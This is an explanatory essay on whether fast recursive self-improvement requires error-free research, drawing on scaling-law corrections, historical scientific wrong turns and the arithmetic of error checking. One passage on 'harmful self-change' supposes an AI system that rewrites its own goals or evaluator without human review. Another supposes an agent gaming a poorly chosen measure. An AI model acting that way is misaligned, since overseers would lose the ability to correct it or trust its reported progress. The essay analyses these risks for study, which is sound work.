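# Does fast recursive self-improvement require error-free research, and would a superintelligence make mistakes as human scientists do?

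## Recursive self-improvement and the kinds of research mistake

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, making them better at the next improvement. If each round takes less time than the one before, progress could become very fast. Whether this happens depends partly on how often research goes wrong, because AI research, like other research, produces failed experiments and findings that later turn out to be mistaken.

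The British mathematician I. J. Good described a form of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In his version, the loop starts only once a machine has surpassed people at every intellectual activity. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", wrote instead of a "seed AI", a starting system that can produce an improved version of itself.

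The term "recursive self-improvement" now covers a range of cases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it only for the most extreme, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says nobody has reached that point. But as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, while people still set most of the goals.

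Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, instead base their main distinction on whether the evaluator stays fixed. The evaluator is whatever decides that a change counts as better, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human judge. "Bounded self-refinement" improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while "open-ended" recursive self-improvement changes the evaluator as well. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

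A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define it more strictly, as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Recursive self-improvement is one route to superintelligence, and they name three others: more computing power, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI systems working together.

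"Fast" here means that years of progress at the earlier pace arrive within months, roughly as the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes it. Genewein and colleagues use a conservative estimate that better algorithms alone cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Five years at that pace would cut it by a factor of 243, and a fast process would achieve the same reduction in perhaps six months. That would be a tenfold speedup, whereas Anthropic's pace of development in late 2026 was only about twice that of a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

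### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a team first chooses to study how a language model could reach the same quality with less computing power. Someone then forms an idea, such as replacing one component of the network with a different design. To test it, the team trains two small models that differ only in that component and records how much computing power each needs to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model with the new component needs a fifth less, the team has to interpret that result by judging whether the difference is real or due to chance, and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger. The team then adopts the change for its next model or drops it, and chooses another question.

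Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran comparisons of this sort on components that developers had already adopted. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older type of network, but multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. A team could therefore measure every component correctly and still badly misjudge their combined effect.

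Interpreting results matters unusually much in this field because the most important experiment is too expensive to repeat. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a developer can typically afford to train its largest model only once. The developer therefore has to choose the settings for that run by judging how the results of small experiments carry over to the larger model.

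In recursive self-improvement, an AI system takes over more and more of these research steps. The changes it adopts at the end of one cycle become part of the system that does the research in the next.

### Four kinds of mistake

The least harmful mistake is the dead end, an attempt that fails and that the researcher recognises as a failure when the results show no effect. The team loses time and computing, but no later work depends on the failed idea. The loss is limited because the researcher recognises the failure and stops. An agent that doesn't stop can go on wasting time and computing indefinitely. Salvaggio describes a 2026 study in which AI agents, working on research questions that human scientists had already tackled, continued with approaches that had become obviously fruitless.

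A false result is a wrong finding that people accept as true and build upon. It comes from a bug or an unfair comparison in the experiment, or from misinterpreting the results. The damage occurs after people adopt the finding, and its extent depends on how long the mistake stands before a check exposes it (the detection time) and how much other work relies on it by then. A check can be any procedure that tests a result, such as a repeat of the experiment, a proof checker or a review.

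Researchers make some mistakes earlier, when they choose a question. A wrong direction is a research programme or set of concepts that people put a lot of work into and later abandon. The people working in it may not notice that the direction is wrong, because every experiment may be sound. They can lose years of effort, though any useful by-products offset some of the loss.

Harmful self-change, which is specific to recursive self-improvement, happens when a system adopts a modification that makes it worse, or that changes its goals or its ability to judge later modifications. Believing a false result leaves a chemist otherwise unchanged, but a system that adopts a flawed modification runs its next cycle with the flaw inside it. If the flaw affects the evaluator, the system may score its own decline as progress. There is no obvious limit to the damage a harmful self-change could do. Chen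 and colleagues consider the most consequential case to be a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" with no human reviewing the change. Anthropic raises a related worry that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors.

Anthropic's essay also lists the judgments that people still make better than its models: choosing problems worth the effort, telling sound results from doubtful ones, and knowing when to give up on an approach. These guard against wrong directions, false results and unrecognised dead ends. So the part of the research cycle that AI systems have been slowest to take over consists largely of catching mistakes.

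### A worked example: how large should a language model be?

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. On a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less text, so a developer has to decide how to split the budget between model size and text.

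In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted curves to the losses. They concluded that, for a computing budget C, the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of training text D only as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the computing should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the later Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on 300 billion tokens of text.

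Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this result 26 months later. They trained over 400 models, some with more than 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best split of a computing budget between model size and training text. All three methods put both exponents near 0.5, so with ten times the budget, the model and the text should each be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, using the same amount of computing as Gopher. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

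To find out where it had come from, Porian and colleagues reproduced the original procedure and then changed it step by step. Their starting figure is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it to 0.73.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Original procedure, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computing in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
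| Also shortening the warmup, the opening phase of gentle training | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

These faults are subtle. Leaving out the last layer understates the compute by roughly 10% in the larger models and roughly 90% in the smallest, which changes the shape of the whole curve. The fixed-length warmup was still running when small models reached their best use of the compute budget. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the error to a similar choice, leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. All these distortions are worst in the small models that were the basis for advice about large ones.

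The correction also had faults. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the earlier error to learning-rate decay, but the table shows that this made little difference. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a more serious problem in the third of the three methods, an equation that predicts loss from N and D. They recovered the data from a published chart and refitted the equation. The original version fitted the data poorly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had used 20. Its confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

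One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed the cause: the team had averaged a quantity instead of summing it, and the fitting program stopped too early. With the fit repaired, the third method also gives about 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a similar check, with a central value of 0.50 and an interval more than forty times wider than the published one. The faulty equation went uncorrected for about two years, during which theorists used its numbers. The main rule held up because two other methods and a full-size model supported it.

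Most of the four kinds of mistake appear in this story. The exponent of 0.73 was a false result. It contributed to a mildly wrong direction, a race for parameter counts in which the largest model of the standard design tripled in size in two years while the amount of training text barely changed. The error seems mild because developers kept scaling and changed only the proportions of parameters to text. The new 20-to-1 ratio is best only for the lowest loss on a fixed training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a smaller one on far more text. The learning-rate test by Porian and colleagues was a dead end as an explanation of the gap. It used about twice as much computing as their earlier experiments, and they moved on.

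The example doesn't include harmful self-change, since GPT-3 had no part in choosing the size of Gopher. If an AI system had used the 2020 rule to size its own successors, each would have been weaker than it could have been, though probably still stronger than the one before. The system could also still have used the loss as an outside measure. Many research questions have no measure that clear, so the example probably makes correction look easier than it usually is.

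In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that the corrected rule cuts the computing needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a factor of 3.7 for 2023, assuming that developers followed the published rules, which outsiders cannot confirm for many models.

The field still advanced quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At that rate, a factor of two to four equals 8 to 16 months of progress, though the comparison is loose because the correction is one of the gains included in the trend. Gopher was four times too large for its computing budget, but it still beat the 57.1% on MMLU that a panel of forecasters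 had predicted for the best model of June 2022. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that models of the modern type, trained by the mistaken rule, were already 352 times as efficient as the older type of network they had replaced.

Gundlach and colleagues find that the two rules perform about equally well at the small scales where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, but that the penalty for using the wrong one grows with model size. With budgets rising about fourfold a year, the penalty would have increased each year that the mistake went unnoticed.

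## The argument that fast progress leaves no room for wrong turns

AI research advanced quickly even while developers followed a mistaken rule for about two years. A common objection to fast recursive self-improvement implies that much greater speed would leave no room for mistakes like that one. In steps, the objection is:

1. Discovery proceeds by trial and error.
2. Wrong turns have cost human science years or decades.
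3. Greater intelligence does not remove wrong turns.
4. A fast process of recursive self-improvement could not afford them.

Therefore, fast recursive self-improvement is unlikely.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, and records of AI agents doing research show how much trial and error remains when machines do the work. The evidence for premise 2 is historical. Premise 3 depends partly on theory about what any reasoner can infer from limited data, and partly on the mistakes that the most capable people and machines still make. Premise 4 is largely arithmetic, because the harm from mistakes depends on how often they happen and how long they go uncorrected. The measured pace of AI development also matters, as does the possibility that a system could damage its own judgement and stop finding its mistakes.

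Premise 3 is only that some wrong turns would remain, but the conclusion also requires that they still take a lot of time or resources. A superintelligence that took every wrong turn in the history of physics, but abandoned each within an hour, would satisfy the first three premises and still advance quickly.

### Mistakes or diminishing returns?

Several sceptics have defended parts of this argument, but some of them rely mainly on a different objection, diminishing returns. On that view, each improvement takes more work than the last because researchers have already found the easy ones. The argument from wrong turns wouldn't apply to a laboratory that never made mistakes, but that laboratory would still face diminishing returns.

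In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), Alexander Kruel, writing on LessWrong as XiXiDu, compared intelligence to a searchlight for discoveries that nobody knew to look for. Intelligence can plan ahead and run experiments, which evolution can't, but Kruel thought that both "rely on dumb luck when it comes to genuine novelty". He suspected that the noisiness of the human brain helps, because distracted people stray from the path that the evidence supports and sometimes discover something. If so, a more disciplined reasoner might miss some discoveries by avoiding wrong turns.

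Kruel also argued that discoveries may grow further apart as intelligence rises. An intelligence explosion requires the reach of the search to grow faster than the distance between discoveries. Suppose each discovery makes the search 20% faster, but the next one takes 10% more searching. Each discovery then takes about 8% less time than the one before (1.1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.92), and progress accelerates. If the next one takes 30% more searching, each discovery takes about 8% longer and progress slows. If half of all searches fail, every discovery takes twice as long, but in the first example each still takes 8% less time than the one before. A constant failure rate therefore delays the acceleration without preventing it. Kruel measured neither the reach nor the distance, so the argument is a reason for doubt and not an estimate.

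One of his questions was why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from only the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017, playing about 44 million games against itself in nine hours and overtaking the leading chess program on the way. Its first games were close to random play. Progress can therefore be fast despite a great deal of luck and failure, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

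In January 2025, the LessWrong author juggins raised an objection that concerns only error. The usual story of recursive self-improvement is "too clean", juggins wrote, because the AI in it succeeds at everything significant once it has passed human level. On this view, people gain practical knowledge mainly by trying things and recording what happened. A superintelligence attempting something radically new would have no such record, and there is always a harder problem to attempt. One reply is that records of other people's failures, such as those in books, reduce the number of new failures a learner needs, and that a superintelligence could probably learn more from existing records than people have. The prospect of mistakes doesn't reassure juggins, because a superintelligence that made an error in some advanced branch of physics could kill people by accident. The objection supports premises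 1 and 3, but progress that includes mistakes can still be fast.

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list from 2011, includes a version of the argument that does address speed: intelligence requires experience and learning, so there is a limit to how fast it can improve. That limit depends on how quickly a system can get the experience. AlphaZero got its experience in hours by playing chess against itself, but a system that needs to observe a crop growing has to wait for it to grow.

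In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential. The word "lossy" suggests a copy that gets slightly worse each time, as if errors were piling up. Most of the losses Lambert describes are of another kind. People will still decide which projects get the computing power, and a company is unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of it to an unsupervised system. He also expects each additional AI agent to contribute less than the last, and illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share p of a task can be split among N workers, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

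1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, a hundred agents speed it up about 9.2 times, and ten thousand speed it up less than ten times. The limit comes from the 10% that can't be divided, so it applies even if no agent makes a mistake.

Two points in Lambert's essay do concern error. He points out that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but that a model that scores higher on accuracy is often no more useful to the people who work with it. An agent that mistakes a better score for a more useful model has produced a false result. He also notes that agents built on similar models tend to draw on the same range of ideas. A thousand of them may therefore pursue the same unproductive idea.

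Ramez Naam's case rests almost entirely on diminishing returns. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest to sustain itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also treats the loop's strength as the central question: whether better models speed up the next improvements enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability yields less extra speed, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. The loop could be too weak for all these reasons even if the research contained no errors.

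The claim about acceleration and Lambert's straight line both look weaker than they did in September 2026. Smith quotes a November METR report that found an acceleration at Anthropic that faster growth in training compute did not explain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. The finding concerns one company and doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, but progress did speed up while the models and the people using them were still making mistakes.

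Narayanan and Kapoor make a fuller argument from error, about science in general, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). The yearly number of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They doubt that diminishing returns explain much of this, because new tools keep opening fields with easy discoveries. They are more worried that AI will help scientists produce flawed work faster than anyone can find the flaws. But they also argue that software companies are better at correcting errors, because tests or customers expose bugs and a company that ignores them loses business, whereas few people have much incentive to correct a flawed paper. AI developers resemble software companies in some respects, so the argument applies less strongly to them than to academic science.

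### Two long wrong turns

Premise 2 is true, but the decades it refers to include several kinds of delay. Sometimes nobody had an instrument that could collect the evidence. Sometimes the experiments were slow. Sometimes the evidence was available, but scientists were committed to another view or weren't paying attention. Faster thinking would shorten these delays by very different amounts.

For most of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light was a wave in a medium called the luminiferous ether, which filled all of space. This was reasonable, because the wave theory explained a great deal and every other wave they knew of travelled through something. If the Earth moved through the ether, the time light takes to make a round trip should vary slightly with direction. The difference would depend on (v/c)², where v is the Earth's speed of about 30 kilometres a second and c is the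 speed of light. That comes to one part in a hundred million, which James Clerk Maxwell judged in 1879 to be too small to observe.

Albert Michelson tried anyway, and in 1881 he built an instrument that split a beam of light, sent the halves along paths at right angles and compared them when they returned. He found no effect, but he had overestimated the expected effect by a factor of two, so the result proved little. In 1887 he and Edward Morley repeated the experiment with a much longer light path, taking the decisive readings in five days. The pattern of light and dark bands should have shifted by 0.4 of a band's width, but they found less than a twentieth of that shift.

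Physicists then kept the ether theory for another 18 years. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each proposed that objects shrink in their direction of motion by exactly enough to hide the effect. Albert Einstein dispensed with the ether in 1905. His argument drew on Lorentz's theoretical work after 1887, but it needed almost no evidence that physicists didn't already have that year. Faster thinking might have removed most of the 18-year delay. It could have done less to shorten the decades before 1881, except by showing sooner that an instrument like Michelson's was possible.

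Belief in the ether also did less damage than its persistence suggests. Physics advanced rapidly for decades despite this serious mistake in its foundations. Maxwell used a mechanical model of the ether to work out his equations of electromagnetism, and physicists kept the equations after they abandoned the ether. The equations implied that radio waves exist, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the late 1880s, when most physicists still believed in the ether.

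Geologists made the opposite mistake with continental drift, rejecting a theory that was broadly right. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since moved apart, citing the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America and the matching rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea for about half a century. Some of their objections were sound. The forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move continents, and he relied on measurements that implied Greenland was moving by metres a year, when it actually moves a few centimetres.

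By 1931 Arthur Holmes had proposed a better mechanism for continental drift, slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust, but few geologists took it up. The evidence that changed their minds lay on the ocean floor, which nobody could survey in detail until after the Second World War. Ships towing magnetic instruments found stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and, as it cools and spreads, records reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. Lawrence Morley had the same idea that year, but two journals rejected his paper. Within about five years, most geologists had accepted that the continents move.

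| Cause of delay | Ether | Continental drift | Would faster thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | No sufficiently sensitive instrument until the 1880s | No detailed surveys of the ocean floor until the 1950s | Partly, by showing sooner what to measure |
| Slow experiments | Minor: five days of readings in 1887 | Major: ships had to cross the ocean line by line | Very little |
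| Human careers and attention | Physicists patched the theory for 18 years | Geologists neglected Holmes's mechanism for about 30 years | Yes, probably a great deal |

The division isn't exact, because some of the evidence was missing for lack of interest. If more geologists had taken Holmes seriously, they might have pressed for surveys of the ocean floor. Some geologists, notably Alexander du Toit in South Africa, accepted drift long before the surveys, on much the same evidence that others dismissed. So a better reasoner in 1931 could at least have given the theory a substantial probability, though reasoning alone could not have produced a map of the ocean floor.

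An AI system has no academic career to protect, and a company can replace one model with another in months, without waiting for a generation of scientists to retire. This removes some of the delay in abandoning mistaken ideas. But if the new model learned from the same material and shares the old one's assumptions, it won't bring the fresh opinions that a new generation of scientists can.

AI research resembles the ether case more than the geological one. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers can usually get evidence by paying for computing time, although a large training run can take months however fast the system thinks. The mistaken scaling rule is a favourable example because Porian and colleagues later traced its causes using models about the same size as those in the original study. Researchers could have exposed much of the error in 2020 if they had run the right comparison.

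A wrong direction can also last because it produces accurate predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Whenever a planet strayed from its predicted path, they added an epicycle, a small extra circle in its orbit, and the predictions became accurate again. The theory that put the Sun at the centre was simpler but no more accurate, so comparing their predictions couldn't show which was right. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* raises the same concern about current AI, which is very good at prediction within an existing framework. It suggests that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly without ever discovering radio. If more capable systems share this weakness, it is a good reason to believe premise 3, at least for wrong directions.

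### What "few mistakes" could mean

Premise 4 implies that a fast process must make few mistakes. That could mean few in total, few per unit of progress, or few that go uncaught.

Research can progress quickly even if it produces many mistakes in total. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments a month, with the same failure rate, makes ten times as many mistakes and ten times as many discoveries. AlphaZero lost millions of games to itself in an afternoon. Those losses didn't stop it from improving quickly, because the rules of chess determined the result of each game immediately.

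Requiring few mistakes per unit of progress is more reasonable than requiring none, since every failure uses up time and computing. But AI research has already advanced quickly with researchers making mistakes at the ordinary human rate. A system could progress ten times faster by making ten times as many attempts in the same period, even if the same share of them failed.

This second demand would be severe in one situation. Suppose the supply of computing for experiments is fixed, each successful experiment brings the same gain, and 90% of the computing goes to failures. Eliminating every failure would then speed up progress exactly tenfold, so a tenfold speedup would require error-free research. But developers keep buying more computing, and better algorithms let them run more experiments of a given size on the same machines. A more capable system might also choose experiments with larger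 gains. The demand becomes serious only if all of these fail to keep up with the rising amount of computing needed for tests on the largest models.

Uncaught mistakes are different, because later work builds on them, and a faster process builds more in the same time. The scaling error stood for 26 months. If research had been ten times faster and the error had still taken 26 months to find, researchers would have done almost 22 years' worth of work at the old pace before finding it, some of it relying on the error. This makes premise 4 plausible, but the premise still depends on two assumptions, that finding mistakes doesn't speed up along with everything else and that the uncaught ones do serious harm. The second doesn't always hold, since physics flourished during the most of a century that physicists believed in the ether, though a flaw in the system's own evaluator would be much more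 dangerous.

The delay a process can tolerate also depends on how fast it is supposed to be. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord examines growth that would, in theory, become infinite at a definite date. He shows that this requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Such growth would be impossible if every cycle had to include even a week of checking. A tenfold speedup doesn't require cycles to become that short, and could leave room for weeks of checking in each one.

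Much therefore depends on whether AI research has checks that expose its mistakes quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, partly because AI has advanced so fast in fields where machines can check the answers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he lists measures that would work for AI research too: the loss on text a model hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. An improvement on only one measure would be suspect.

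Patel was answering Cindy Wu, who had objected that choosing the measure is most of the work. A badly chosen measure encourages the system to game it, and the result "requires costly fixes later". The scaling error partly supports both of them. Loss was a good enough measure to expose the mistake, but only after Hoffmann and colleagues had thought to question the rule. According to Turing Post, current agents can try one variation after another but rarely stop to consider that the whole approach may be wrong. They might not notice the problem from their scores, which can keep improving under a wrong approach, as the astronomers' predictions did with each new epicycle.

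## How error rates, checking and speed combine

Suppose a research project takes n steps in a row, each step goes wrong with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent and nobody checks for them, the project succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^n

If any error is fatal, a system with a 1% error rate per step would succeed at a 1,000-step project about 4 times in 100,000. To succeed half the time, it would have to cut its error rate to about 0.07% per step. If research worked like this, premise 4 would be right, because a faster process would only reach its first fatal error sooner.

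Now add a check after each step. The check catches a share c of the errors, and whenever it catches one, the system does the step again. Each attempt is either right (probability 1 − p), wrong but missed by the check (p(1 − c)), or wrong and caught (pc). Only the first two outcomes let the project move on, so the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

For 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate, the results are:

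| Share of errors caught | Error rate of accepted steps | Chance that all 1,000 are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% |

The system makes about ten mistakes in every row of this table, and the rows differ only in how many remain after checking. Retrying adds little work, since the system repeats at most about one step in a hundred.

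The calculation assumes that the check never rejects correct work, that it uses almost no resources, and that errors are independent. The first assumption matters least. If the check also rejects 10% of correct steps, a project with a 95% catch rate needs about 12% more steps, and its chance of success drops from 60% to 57%. Even a check that rejects half of all correct work only doubles the number of steps and leaves a 36% chance of success. The chance falls because each extra attempt could produce a wrong answer that passes the check.

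When checks take a lot of resources, the system can check less often. Suppose it checks every ten steps, repeats all ten if it finds a fault, and still detects 95% of faulty blocks. The chance of success is 59%, almost the same as before, with a tenth as many checks and about 10% more steps. Checking every hundred steps lowers the chance to 44% and requires two and a half times as many steps. If the system checks only once, at the end, more than 99.9% of the results that pass are wrong, because almost every attempt contains an error by then and the check misses one faulty attempt in twenty.

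The calculation depends most on the assumption that errors are independent from one attempt to the next. Suppose the 1% error rate instead comes from ten particular steps that the system always gets wrong. Retrying those steps never produces a right answer, and each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing the check. A system that retries until it passes will end up accepting a wrong answer for every one of these steps, after 20 attempts on average. If it gives up after three attempts, it will leave about 86% of them unsolved, but it will know which ones they are.

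Repeated attempts by real AI agents at the same problem are far from independent. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, collected results from tests in which agents fix software faults. One agent solved 33.2% of the problems on its first attempt. If the attempts had been independent, five would have solved 86.7%, but five fresh starts solved only 49.5%. For another agent, the prediction was 79.0% and the result was 44.1%. Some problems were too hard for these agents however often they tried. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar finding from METR's data. When a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent attempts.

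Yang also argues that failed attempts do harm if they stay in the agent's context, the text it works from. A third agent, which did keep its failed attempts, solved 76.1% of problems at the first try and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. From this Yang calculates that a failure makes each later step about seven times as likely to go wrong. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from one company's results for its own product, and the calculation has a free parameter chosen to match them. The agents that started afresh fell even further short of the rate expected from independent attempts, so the difficulty of some problems could explain the whole gap.

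### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Designers of early computers faced a similar problem because vacuum tubes often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), John von Neumann asked how far good design could make up for unreliable parts. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an accident.

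His first method was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Copies that are wrong 10% of the time give a wrong majority 2.8% of the time. But the part that takes the vote can fail too. If it does so with probability ε, the error rate after the vote is

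ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Von Neumann then considered a machine that does this at every stage. If ε is above one in six, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss. Below one in six, the error rate settles at a constant level. For parts that fail 1% of the time, that level is about 1.03%, whether the machine has ten stages or ten million. In the unchecked chain, by contrast, every extra step reduces the chance of success.

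The one-in-six limit applies to the most favourable arrangement of parts. Von Neumann also described a method that would work on any network. His proof that it worked covered only parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time, though he thought more copying could raise that limit. Each extra layer of the network roughly tripled the number of parts the method needed, so a network ten layers deep would need about 59,000 times as many, and he called the procedure impractical.

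His second method, multiplexing, sends each signal along a bundle of wires. The machine reads a bundle as "yes" if nearly all its wires are active and as "no" if hardly any are. Ordinary operations gradually blur this difference, so the machine also needs stages that only restore it, by taking majority votes among small groups of wires. If about 21% of the wires are wrong before such a stage, about 12% are wrong after it. With a large enough bundle, the final error can be as small as the designer likes, even though every part remains unreliable. The method works only if the wires fail independently, so the machine has to keep shuffling them. Gács (1986) concludes that, in general, computing with unreliable parts requires a great deal of parallel work, and that stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it.

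Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to language models. Their system asks a model the same question repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead. If there are two possible answers and each vote is wrong with probability p, the winning answer is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At a 10% error rate, each vote is nine times as likely to be for the right answer as for the wrong one. If voting continues until one answer leads by three, the odds that it is right are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, which leaves an error rate of about 0.14%. This takes 3.7 votes on average. A simple majority of three votes would leave an error rate of 2.8%.

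Each extra vote in the required lead makes the error about nine times rarer. In a chain of 1,000 steps, a lead of three gives a 25% chance of getting every step right, and a lead of five gives 98%. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total number of votes grows in proportion to s × ln s. But voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a lead of three selects the right answer 23% of the time.

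Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that had to produce the whole solution at once usually failed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues instead had each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, choose one move, given only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They accepted a move only once it led by three votes, and they discarded very long or wrongly formatted answers as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

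The system made every move correctly. It needed more than three million calls to a cheap model, but the more advanced alternatives would have cost thousands of dollars more. About one short answer in a thousand was wrong, which implies that the model made thousands of mistakes while producing the perfect solution. The first few votes settled nearly all the moves, though one took 18 rounds.

The steps had to be small. If each call produced many moves, two calls would rarely produce the same sequence, and the number of calls needed to reach a lead would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

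The puzzle suits this method unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every step had the same form and one right answer, and the current position contained all the information needed for the next move. A short computer program could have solved it. Some parts of AI research are similar, such as carrying out a long, fully specified series of experiments. But choosing what to investigate is different, and if all the copies of a model favour the same wrong direction, the vote will select it.

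### How errors accumulate in AI agents

The chain formula treats every step as equally risky. Toby Ord made the same assumption about AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, and then finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in the task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The length at which it succeeds half the time, h, is then its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

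2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of ten hours would complete a quarter of 20-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take just over three hours, and 99% only of tasks that take less than nine minutes. If the model is right, an agent that looks impressive at a 50% success rate is still far from able to work unchecked.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate. A more flexible curve, fitted to METR's data, replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k. The risk is constant if k is 1 and seems to fall as a task goes on if k is smaller. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the ten-hour agent completes about 6% of 100-hour tasks instead of 0.1%, but it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. Ord considers such 99% figures deeply uncertain, because another curve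 that fits the data slightly better gives a task length about 20 times as long.

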